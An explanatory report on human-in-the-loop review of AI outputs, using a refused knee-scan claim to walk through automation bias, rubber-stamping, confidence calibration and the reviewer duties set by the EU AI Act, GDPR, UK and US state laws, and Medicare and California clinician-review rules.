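# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems: what it requires, who is competent to do it and when it is mandatory

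## What human-in-the-loop oversight is

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person examines an AI system's output and approves, changes or rejects it before it can take effect. Hospitals, insurers, banks and public agencies use it, mostly where a wrong output could deprive someone of money, treatment or a legal right. The person who examines the output, called the reviewer, usually works for the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. The organisation that builds or sells the system is its provider.

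In health care, people often propose such review for "health claims", which can mean either insurance claims or statements about health. An insurance claim is a request that a health insurer pay for care, including a request for prior authorization, the approval that a doctor or patient seeks before treatment. A health statement is an assertion about illness, treatment, diet or a product's effect on health, such as a chatbot's statement that a supplement lowers blood pressure. This report covers both. A reviewer of insurance claims decides about one patient's file at a time, while a reviewer of health statements checks whether each statement is true, ideally before anyone acts on it.

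### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Oversight arrangements can be sorted by what happens if the person does nothing. In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks an insurer to pay for an MRI scan of a patient's knee. The insurer's AI system recommends refusal, but the employee who handles such cases has gone home for the day.

- Human-in-the-loop: the request waits. No refusal goes out until the reviewer acts.
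- Human-on-the-loop: the refusal goes out at midnight. Someone watches the stream of decisions and could have stopped this one, but it needed nobody's consent.
- Full automation: the refusal goes out, and nobody was in a position to stop it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, put the same test in causal terms. A person in the loop is a gate, without whom the process yields no decision at all. A person on the loop is a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. They draw the line this sharply because an influential older scale of automation levels blurs it. On that scale, "the computer acts if the human approves" is level 5 and "the human has a limited time to veto" is level 6, as though the second were only slightly more automatic. For the knee patient the two are very different. When the reviewer is overworked, an approval requirement produces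 a delay and a veto window produces a refusal. (Delay can hurt a patient too. A gate guarantees only that the AI output does not take effect by default.)

The test applies to a type of decision, and one product may make several types. An insurer's system could approve requests automatically and send only the refusals to a reviewer, making it fully automatic for approvals and human-in-the-loop for refusals. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.

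The term "human-in-the-loop" doesn't reliably show which arrangement a deployer has. The clinical-research consultant Donatella Ballerini (2026) writes in *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control* that many systems advertised as human-in-the-loop are in practice human-on-the-loop. In machine learning, the term can also refer to people who label training examples, which is a different job.

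### The steps of a review

Suppose the insurer puts its reviewer in the loop. The output arrives in the reviewer's queue as "refuse", with a ground: the policy covers a knee scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and the system found no physiotherapy on file. Beside it the screen shows a confidence score of 80%, a number for how likely the system takes its output to be right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), recommends that systems supply both a confidence score and a clear rationale, so that the person in charge can assess the output. (The EDPS is the authority that supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data.)

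The score and rationale are not enough for this case, because the rationale is coherent but wrong. The doctor's faxed notes include, on page 14, a physiotherapist's letter about eight weeks of treatment. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary cannot discover this, so the reviewer needs to see the request, the notes and the policy clause.

Next the reviewer forms a judgment. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, a deployer can ask for the reviewer's own decision before revealing the system's output, which makes it easier to notice when the output is swaying people.

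The next step is the approval action, a deliberate act such as signing off this one case, without which the refusal has no effect. Our reviewer has found the letter, so instead of signing, they change the refusal to an approval, which is called an override. The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. The reviewer also stores a reason with the case, called the recorded rationale: "Eight weeks of physiotherapy documented, p. 14; criterion met." The EDPS mentions explanations mainly for outputs that the reviewer rejects, but asking for them only in those cases makes it quicker to agree with the system.

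If the reviewer had signed the refusal, the patient could still appeal, or an auditor could draw the case from the log of decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes both checks, along with a record of every override, and gives 10% as an example of the share of logged decisions to sample. These checks can correct the decision and expose a pattern of bad ones, but the patient goes without the scan in the meantime, and a 10% sample misses any particular case nine times out of ten.

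### Confidence scores and calibration

The EDPS checklist defines a confidence score as a measure of the "certainty or reliability" of a prediction. Certainty and reliability can differ, since a system can give high scores to outputs that are often wrong. A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% are right.

Suppose the insurer's system recommends 1,000 refusals, each with a score of 80%. If a careful check finds 800 of them correct, the scores are calibrated. If it finds only 600 correct, the system is overconfident, and a reviewer who trusts the scores will expect 200 mistakes when there are 400.

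Good calibration does not tell the reviewer which refusals are wrong, and two calibrated systems can differ a lot in how much they help. Compare the first system, in its calibrated version, with a second that scores 500 of the refusals at 95% and the other 500 at 65%:

| | Scores | Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals among the 500 files the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1,000 at 80% | 200 | about 100 (any 500 files) |
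| Second system | 500 at 95%, 500 at 65% | 25 + 175 = 200 | 175 (the 65% files) |

Both systems are calibrated and both make 200 mistakes, but a reviewer with time for only half the files can reach far more of those mistakes with the second system. This advantage depends on the scores being accurate. If the 95% group were right only 80% of the time, the files the reviewer had decided to skip would contain 100 wrong refusals instead of 25.

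An insurer can measure calibration only on cases where somebody has established the right answer. When a patient doesn't contest a refusal, nobody has established whether it was right, so the insurer has to check a sample of these cases.

Psychologists use "calibration" differently. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) explains "trust calibration" as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually do. A reviewer can therefore trust a system too much or too little even when its scores are well calibrated.

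### Automation bias

The worry about misplaced trust is older than modern AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the human in the loop to aviation, where the person must prevent harm, and to autonomous weapons and machine learning. The aviation industry automated flight systems largely to reduce human error. Bainbridge (1983) observed that automating process control, the running of industrial plants, can leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that the operator, who now mostly watches, has fewer chances to practise.

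Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes a formal definition from earlier work, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the reviewer signs the knee-scan refusal although the physiotherapist's letter is in the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the insurer's system also marks urgent requests but does not mark this one, although the doctor's notes describe a fever and a hot, swollen joint, possible signs of infection. The reviewer sees no flag and leaves the request in the ordinary queue.

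In an experiment described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka produced both errors. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that prompted them. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments never were. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt, while students without the aid missed 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Yet the aided students did better over all 100 events, because the aid was usually right. The bias is hard to get rid of largely because relying on the aid helps most of the time. Students at a simulator are weak evidence about trained professionals, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also reports both kinds of error in a health-care task.

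*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias, which matters for choosing a remedy. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A screen that displays the letter on page 14 might help a reviewer who never opened that page, but it would probably change little for one who read the letter and still signed the refusal.

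### Rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is routinely approving outputs without examining them. It can grow out of automation bias, but it does not require trust in the system. A reviewer with 300 files and one afternoon may distrust the software and still approve everything. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and repeatedly ask for permission. After enough prompts, users stop paying attention to what they approve. The EDPS argues that when people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated, whoever formally decides. Lawmakers have tried to rule this out by requiring meaningful human involvement, which means that a decision counts as automated unless a person has a real part in it.

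Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from the agreement rate alone. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This may be rubber-stamping, but if the system were right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would also agree with it in 95% of cases. Deployers can test reviewers better by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases, because a reviewer who approves one has either not looked at it or not understood it.

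### Whether an approver is an overseer

Researchers disagree about whether being a "human in the loop" counts as oversight. Baum and Laux treat the two as different roles. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a process and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. An overseer stands outside the ordinary chain of decisions, whereas someone who must approve every output is part of it, so approving outputs does not by itself make that person an overseer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt this taxonomy and conclude that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

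Most laws and guidance use the terms differently. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, treat human-in-the-loop as one degree of oversight. They define it as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle" (quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). A mere capability to intervene is closer to Baum and Laux's switch than to their gate, so the guidelines also use "in the loop" in a slightly different sense. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) likewise lists in-the-loop and on-the-loop as two forms of oversight, and reserves on-the-loop for low-risk systems. The EDPS thinks oversight can matter most before an output takes effect. Ballerini disagrees most with Baum and Laux, and denies that simply reviewing outputs after the fact is effective oversight.

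*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Baum and Laux co-wrote, separates a task layer, where people work with the AI system, from an oversight layer above it, but applies the distinction inconsistently. In its brain-scan example, the radiologists who review the AI's findings belong to the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits them belongs to the oversight layer. Elsewhere, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for a single patient is an example of real-time oversight.

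Baum and Laux are right that an approval requirement does not by itself amount to oversight, and few of their opponents would disagree. Their stronger claim, that the role of approver is never an oversight role, is more a definition than a finding. They accept that one person can hold both roles, and the reviewer who opened page 14 and reversed the refusal plausibly did. But they are concerned about this arrangement because someone whose signature keeps the process moving has less distance from it and may be under pressure to keep signing. They propose either a second, independent person who looks at patterns across many cases, or a design that shows reviewers where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. At the insurer, the second person could be a medical director who has no queue to clear and who asks why one reviewer has not overridden any refusals since March.

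## Where general law requires a human reviewer

General laws, which apply across industries and not only to health care, rarely explicitly require a person to approve each AI output. They involve people in three other ways, and the refused knee scan would be treated differently under each.

- **An oversight duty.** People must oversee the system while it is in use. The insurer would have to appoint someone who can understand the system and stop it, though that person might never see this particular refusal. The EU's AI Act works this way.
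- **An involvement threshold.** Automated decisions carry extra duties, and a decision escapes them if a person takes a real part in it. The insurer would have less to do if a reviewer properly examined the refusal first. EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules all contain such a threshold.
- **A review right.** The automated refusal goes out, and the patient can then ask for a person to look at it again. The laws with an involvement threshold also provide for this in some form.

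A deployer can satisfy an oversight duty with someone on the loop, who monitors the system without approving each output, and a right to review helps only after the output has taken effect. In Europe, data protection law is therefore more likely than the AI Act to lead to a person reviewing the refusal of a health insurance claim before it is sent.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024, although many of its duties start later. Its human oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, meaning those whose intended purpose is listed in the act's Annex III and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

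Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The amount of oversight needed depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used.

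Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a high-risk system that ranks waiting patients by urgency, and a nurse oversees it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable the nurse to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. **Understand its limits.** The nurse must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. If it ranks small children badly, the nurse needs to know that.
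2. **Watch for automation bias.** The nurse must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The article names automation bias explicitly, and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.
3. **Interpret the output.** If the screen shows "urgency 7", the nurse must be able to tell what the 7 means, with whatever interpretation tools are available.
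4. **Disregard it.** The nurse must be able to decide not to use the system in a given situation, or to override or reverse its output.
5. **Stop it.** There must be a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For a triage system this presumably means that the nurses can go back to ranking patients themselves, with the list of patients intact.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it requires only awareness of the bias. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their aid could be wrong and still relied on it too much. A warning in the manual might therefore satisfy the provision but do little to reduce reviewers' overreliance on the system.

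None of the five points requires anyone to approve a ranking before it takes effect. The system could reorder the queue all night and still comply, provided the nurse watching it could notice a bad ranking and reverse it.

Article 14 does require approval in advance for one use, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A hospital whose cameras searched for a missing patient with dementia would presumably need two members of staff to confirm the match. A second person who sees the first one's answer may just repeat it, but the article doesn't specify how to keep the two judgments independent.

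The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems, so the strictest rule in Article 14 may bind fairly few deployers.

### What Article 26 demands of the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This addresses cases such as a hospital that buys a system with a good override button but puts someone in charge who doesn't dare to press it.

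The act defines none of these four terms, and it names no profession, qualification or number of training hours. For the triage system, a sensible reading is roughly that competence means enough clinical knowledge to see when a patient with chest pain has been ranked too low, and that training covers the system itself. Authority would mean that the nurse can move the patient up without asking a manager, and support would include enough staff on the shift for someone to check the ranking. Because "necessary" ties the standard to the task, a hospital would struggle to defend appointing an administrator with no clinical background, even though no clause forbids it.

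Deployers may decide how to organise their staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures. They must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, generally for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation they already hold under financial services law. A log might show that a nurse moved a patient from ninth to first at 02:14, but Article 26 does not require the nurse to write down why. Recording the reason is good practice, and an auditor would want to see it.

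### Which health uses are high-risk

Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, contains four entries that touch health directly:

- systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them
- risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance
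- systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise emergency services such as medical aid, or triage emergency patients
- systems that public authorities use to assess risks, including health risks, posed by people entering the EU

AI in a medical device is high-risk under the separate route for regulated products if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device needs a third-party conformity assessment.

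The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude claims management from the high-risk entry for insurance, on the ground that checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, is a different task from assessing a customer's risk or setting a premium. The Commission acknowledges that the result can affect what people get out of their insurance. On this reading, a private insurer's knee-scan system is not high-risk, and Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to it. Both articles would apply if a public authority used much the same software to decide whether a resident was entitled to a publicly funded scan, although a patient might not notice any difference between the two refusals.

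This could still change. The guidelines are not binding, the European Commission notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, and the consultation on the draft ran until July 2026. Some cases are also harder to classify than the physiotherapy rule. The draft defines risk assessment as evaluating someone's risk profile to determine, among other things, whether to deny or deliver insurance services. A system that refused scans to patients because it predicted they would become expensive would be hard to classify as only claims management.

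A system on the high-risk list stays there even if a person reviews its output. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and according to the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change that purpose. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of draft examples, includes a system that assesses applications for healthcare to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth. This system is high-risk even if a case handler decides whether to forward each application. A system that flags possible fraud in applications for sickness benefits is also high-risk, even though a person investigates every flag, because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

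The person's actions matter only for an exemption the draft calls the "filter". It exempts systems that have a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or another minor role, unless they profile people, that is, use personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A chatbot that tells a case handler the applicant's age can qualify, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility cannot. Software that summarises medical reports can also qualify, but only if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

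The condition on summaries may not hold in practice, because deployers buy such software largely so that staff can read less. A summary can omit details such as the physiotherapist's letter on page 14. If handlers stop opening the reports, the exemption depends on a safeguard that is no longer in place.

### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU signed the regulation on 8 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and fast-tracked it so that it would be in place before 2 August, when the duties were originally due to start.

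| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows an official "harmonised" standard, its system is presumed to comply, so the standards will do much to settle what Article 14 means in practice. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. When the briefing was last updated, in October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

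Many older systems will be exempt for longer. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly. An insurer that installs pricing software in 2027 and barely alters it could therefore use it for years without having to comply with Articles 14 and 26. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

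Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording. Providers and deployers used to have to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

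The duty covers every AI system, high-risk or not, so it reaches the private insurer's claims software. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the article requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. The regulator still recommends keeping training records, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. A reviewer also needs knowledge that AI training doesn't provide, such as the medical knowledge to judge whether eight weeks of physiotherapy was the right treatment for that knee.

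### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not object.

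There are three exceptions. A deployer may automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the deployer relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

The rules are stricter for health data, such as the notes in the knee-scan file. Even where one of the exceptions applies, the deployer may use such data for an automated decision only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest. An insurer that has neither basis cannot let the software refuse on its own, so a person must take a real part in the decision. Article 22 does not explicitly require a reviewer, but in this case it does so in practice.

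In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, the court had to determine who makes the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. A woman whose loan application failed asked SCHUFA about her score, and the agency gave her only general information about its method. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decisions.

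The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. It was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 by not formally deciding anything, and the lender would often be unable to explain a score it hadn't produced.

The reasoning plausibly extends to insurance. If an outside company supplies the "refuse" recommendation and the insurer's staff nearly always follow it, the company's output may count as the decision, even though a person at the insurer signs every letter. It is less clear how heavily the staff must rely on the recommendation, since the ruling sets no percentage. A high agreement rate would be relevant evidence but, as with VioGén, not conclusive.

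In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. They were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

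Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement"; the EU text has no such definition. Parliament used the same words in the parallel rule for law enforcement, section 50A in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). When judging whether involvement is meaningful, a deployer must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

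Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use health data and other sensitive categories. Article 22C requires deployers making significant automated decisions to give people information about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

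An online lender can therefore use software to refuse a loan without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as it provides the safeguards. The knee-scan insurer gains much less because its file contains health data. It still needs the patient's explicit consent unless the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* also contrasts the relaxed position for ordinary data with the more onerous rules for sensitive data.

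The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the ICO says the rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person that is both significant and solely automated. The ICO proposes to read "decision" broadly.

According to Chambers' article for employers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, human involvement has to be active and genuine. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome. A reviewer who reads the knee-scan file on Monday, before the letter goes out, can take the refusal outside the rules on automated decisions. If the reviewer reads it on Friday because the patient complained, the decision was already automated and the review is a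 safeguard.

The guidance may change before it is final. The consultation ran until 29 May 2026, and Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final text that summer. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which carries the draft, keeps the previous version available until the new one is final, so deployers need to check which version is current.

### California, Colorado and US federal agencies

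California has the most concrete definition of a human reviewer. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisionmaking cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. Under section 7001(e)(1), technology escapes that description only if a human reviewer meets three requirements:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
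2. The reviewer analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
3. The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A specialist with full authority who thinks that a score of 80% means "80% of the criteria met" fails the first of these requirements. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary of the doctor's notes fails the second. A reviewer who reads the notes themselves but needs a supervisor's permission to override the system fails the third.

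Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must then notify people before using it, explain on request how it reached a result, and in many cases offer an opt-out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision and who meets much the same requirements. Significant decisions include those that provide or deny healthcare services, but California's privacy statute exempts much of the medical information that federal and state health privacy laws already protect. Specific insurance statutes are therefore more likely than these rules to apply to an insurer's reviewers.

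Colorado took a broader approach in 2024 with its AI act, SB 24-205, which covered "consequential decisions" in areas including health care and insurance. As enacted, it let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible, unless delay might endanger the person's life or safety. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, largely to allow time for a rewrite. The 2024 wording shows the original design but is a poor guide to a Colorado deployer's present duties, which depend on the current statute.

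No general US federal statute requires private companies to have a person review AI decisions. For federal agencies, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who operate these systems, ensure suitable human oversight, and offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

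### Whether an involvement threshold rewards token review

Involvement thresholds have a weakness. If a person's participation exempts the deployer from notices, safeguards and appeals, the cheapest response is to hire someone to approve the system's decisions without examining them. A patient who is refused this way could be worse off than under open automation, because nobody has examined the refusal and the patient has no right to ask a person to do so.

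An insurer could save a lot of money by limiting review time. If it gives one reviewer 300 refusals to clear in a four-hour afternoon, it pays for 48 seconds per file. The reviewer has time to sign each refusal, but far too little to read as far as page 14 of the file.

Regulators say that token review does not count. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a decision falls outside the UK rules if a person reviews it and has discretion to alter it, "rather than simply rubber-stamping the machine's determination". California's second requirement excludes a reviewer who looks only at the output. Under SCHUFA, heavy reliance on a score can make the score itself the decision. If the 48-second reviews are a formality, the insurer has been making automated decisions and has broken the duties it hoped to avoid.

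This reading of the law seems right, but it protects the patient only if somebody finds out that the review was not meaningful. The insurer is the first to judge whether its own review is meaningful. If it decides that it is, the patient receives an ordinary refusal with a person's name at the bottom, and no notice that might prompt them to ask about the 48 seconds. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, acknowledges evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". None of the thresholds expressly requires the reviewer to record a reason for each decision, which is the evidence an investigator would most want.

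The AI Act avoids this incentive, because a high-risk system stays high-risk however many people review its output. The drawback is that the system's classification is the same whether the deployer's reviewers are excellent or careless. A threshold at least gives companies a legal reason to pay for good review. It would work better if deployers had to prove that the review was real, for instance with records of which documents reviewers opened and how they handled errors planted to test them.

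### The legal wording on reviewers compared

No law in the table requires the reviewer to belong to a particular profession, unlike the insurance statutes that allow only clinicians to make certain refusals. The "record" column covers only what the listed provisions require. Other duties, such as the GDPR's general duty to demonstrate compliance, may require further records.

| Law | Who must review | When | Competence | Record |
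|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | People whom the deployer assigns to oversight | While the system is in use; no approval of each output | "Necessary competence, training and authority", plus support | Automatic system logs, generally for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, two-person check for remote biometric identification | At least two people, separately | Before any action on a match | Necessary competence, training and authority | Logs that identify the people who verified the match (Article 12) |
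| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with a real part in the decision, or one who intervenes on request | Before the decision, or afterwards where an exception allows automation | Not specified | No reviewer's reason required |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A person with meaningful involvement, or one who intervenes on request | Before the decision takes effect, or afterwards as a safeguard | Not specified in the articles; the ICO expects authority to change the outcome | No reviewer's reason required |
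| California, section 7001(e)(1) (existing uses by 1 January 2027) | A human reviewer | Before the decision; on appeal if the business offers one instead of an opt-out | Can interpret and use the output, and has authority to change the decision | No reviewer's reason required |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 as enacted in 2024 | A person who hears the appeal, if technically feasible | After an adverse decision | Not specified | Impact assessments of the system, for at least three years |
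| US federal agencies, M-25-21 (2025) | Trained operators, and a person who reviews appeals | During use, and after a decision when appropriate | Training suited to the system | An impact assessment of the system |

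## When a clinician must decide a health insurance claim

US insurance rules go further than the general laws because many of them reserve certain refusals for a licensed clinician. In California and several other states, and in the privately run part of Medicare (the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or over or have disabilities), an insurer may not refuse care as medically unnecessary until a clinician has reviewed the request. Approvals rarely need a clinician, so an insurer can automate them.

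### Where AI enters the process

Utilization review is the process insurers use to check whether care is medically necessary. They do it before treatment (prior authorization), during treatment, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. The request for the knee scan passes through four stages, and software can do some of the work in each.

1. **Intake.** The doctor's office sends the request and the notes through a portal or by fax. Software extracts the diagnosis, the treatments tried and the dates.
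2. **Matching to criteria.** The software compares these facts with the insurer's written criteria, such as six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan.
3. **Recommendation.** If the request meets every criterion, the software may approve it at once. Otherwise it may recommend refusal, a smaller amount of care, or a request for more documents.
4. **Letter.** The insurer tells the doctor and patient what it has decided. Software can draft the reasons.

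The clinician usually enters the process between the third and fourth stages. By then, the physiotherapist's letter on page 14 may already have been lost at intake.

In *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, the law professor Amy Monahan (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, most of them for utilization review and prior authorization.

### California's SB 1120

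The best-known rule is *California SB 1120* (2024), which added AI provisions to the state's law on utilization review. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity.

The act doesn't require the reviewer to share the requesting doctor's specialty. A family doctor could presumably decide on the knee scan, since family doctors see many knee problems, but would be a doubtful choice for an unusual cancer drug.

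The clinician must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A clinician who has read only the software's one-line reason for refusal probably could not meet that standard. The act also restricts the tool, which must draw on the patient's own record and may not rely solely on a "group dataset". So an insurer could not refuse the scan just because most patients with similar knees recover without one.

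The act is better read as letting software approve the scan. It allows only clinicians to make "a determination of medical necessity", which seems to cover approvals too, but that restriction appears in a sentence that refers back to the provision on refusals and modifications. Another provision lets ordinary "health plan personnel" approve requests.

California also requires insurers to explain a refusal clearly and give the criteria used and the clinical reasons. The letter to the doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number, so the knee patient's doctor could call and point to page 14. The insurer must decide an ordinary request within five business days and an urgent one within 72 hours of receiving the information it needs. Regulators can inspect the AI tool and fine the insurer for each failure. However, the act does not require clinicians to record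 which documents they opened, so an insurer can send a well-written letter after a very short review.

These requirements apply only when an insurer refuses a claim at least partly on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer does not need a clinician to refuse a claim because the patient's policy has lapsed. The physiotherapy rule probably counts as medical, because it stands in for a judgment about when a scan becomes useful, though an insurer that had written it into the contract as an exclusion might argue otherwise.

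### The Medicare Advantage rules

Many people on Medicare get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The regulations in the eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* require these plans to cover everything that traditional Medicare covers, with few exceptions.

Section 422.566(d), which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a request before a plan refuses all or part of it on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence and "sufficient medical and other expertise, including knowledge of Medicare coverage criteria", so medical expertise alone is not enough.

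The federal section doesn't mention AI, and it applies whether the proposed refusal came from software, a nurse or a clerk. It is slightly looser than California's act because it requires a clinician to review the refusal rather than make the determination. A careful clinician would do the same work under either wording, but an insurer whose clinicians merely confirm what the software proposes could more easily argue that it complied with the federal one.

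Since 2024, a second rule, section 422.101(c), has required plans to base decisions about medical necessity on factors that include the patient's medical history, the doctors' recommendations and the clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told plans in February 2024 that an algorithm would not comply with this rule if it based decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own details. A separate rule on notices requires plans to give the patient the specific reasons for a refusal.

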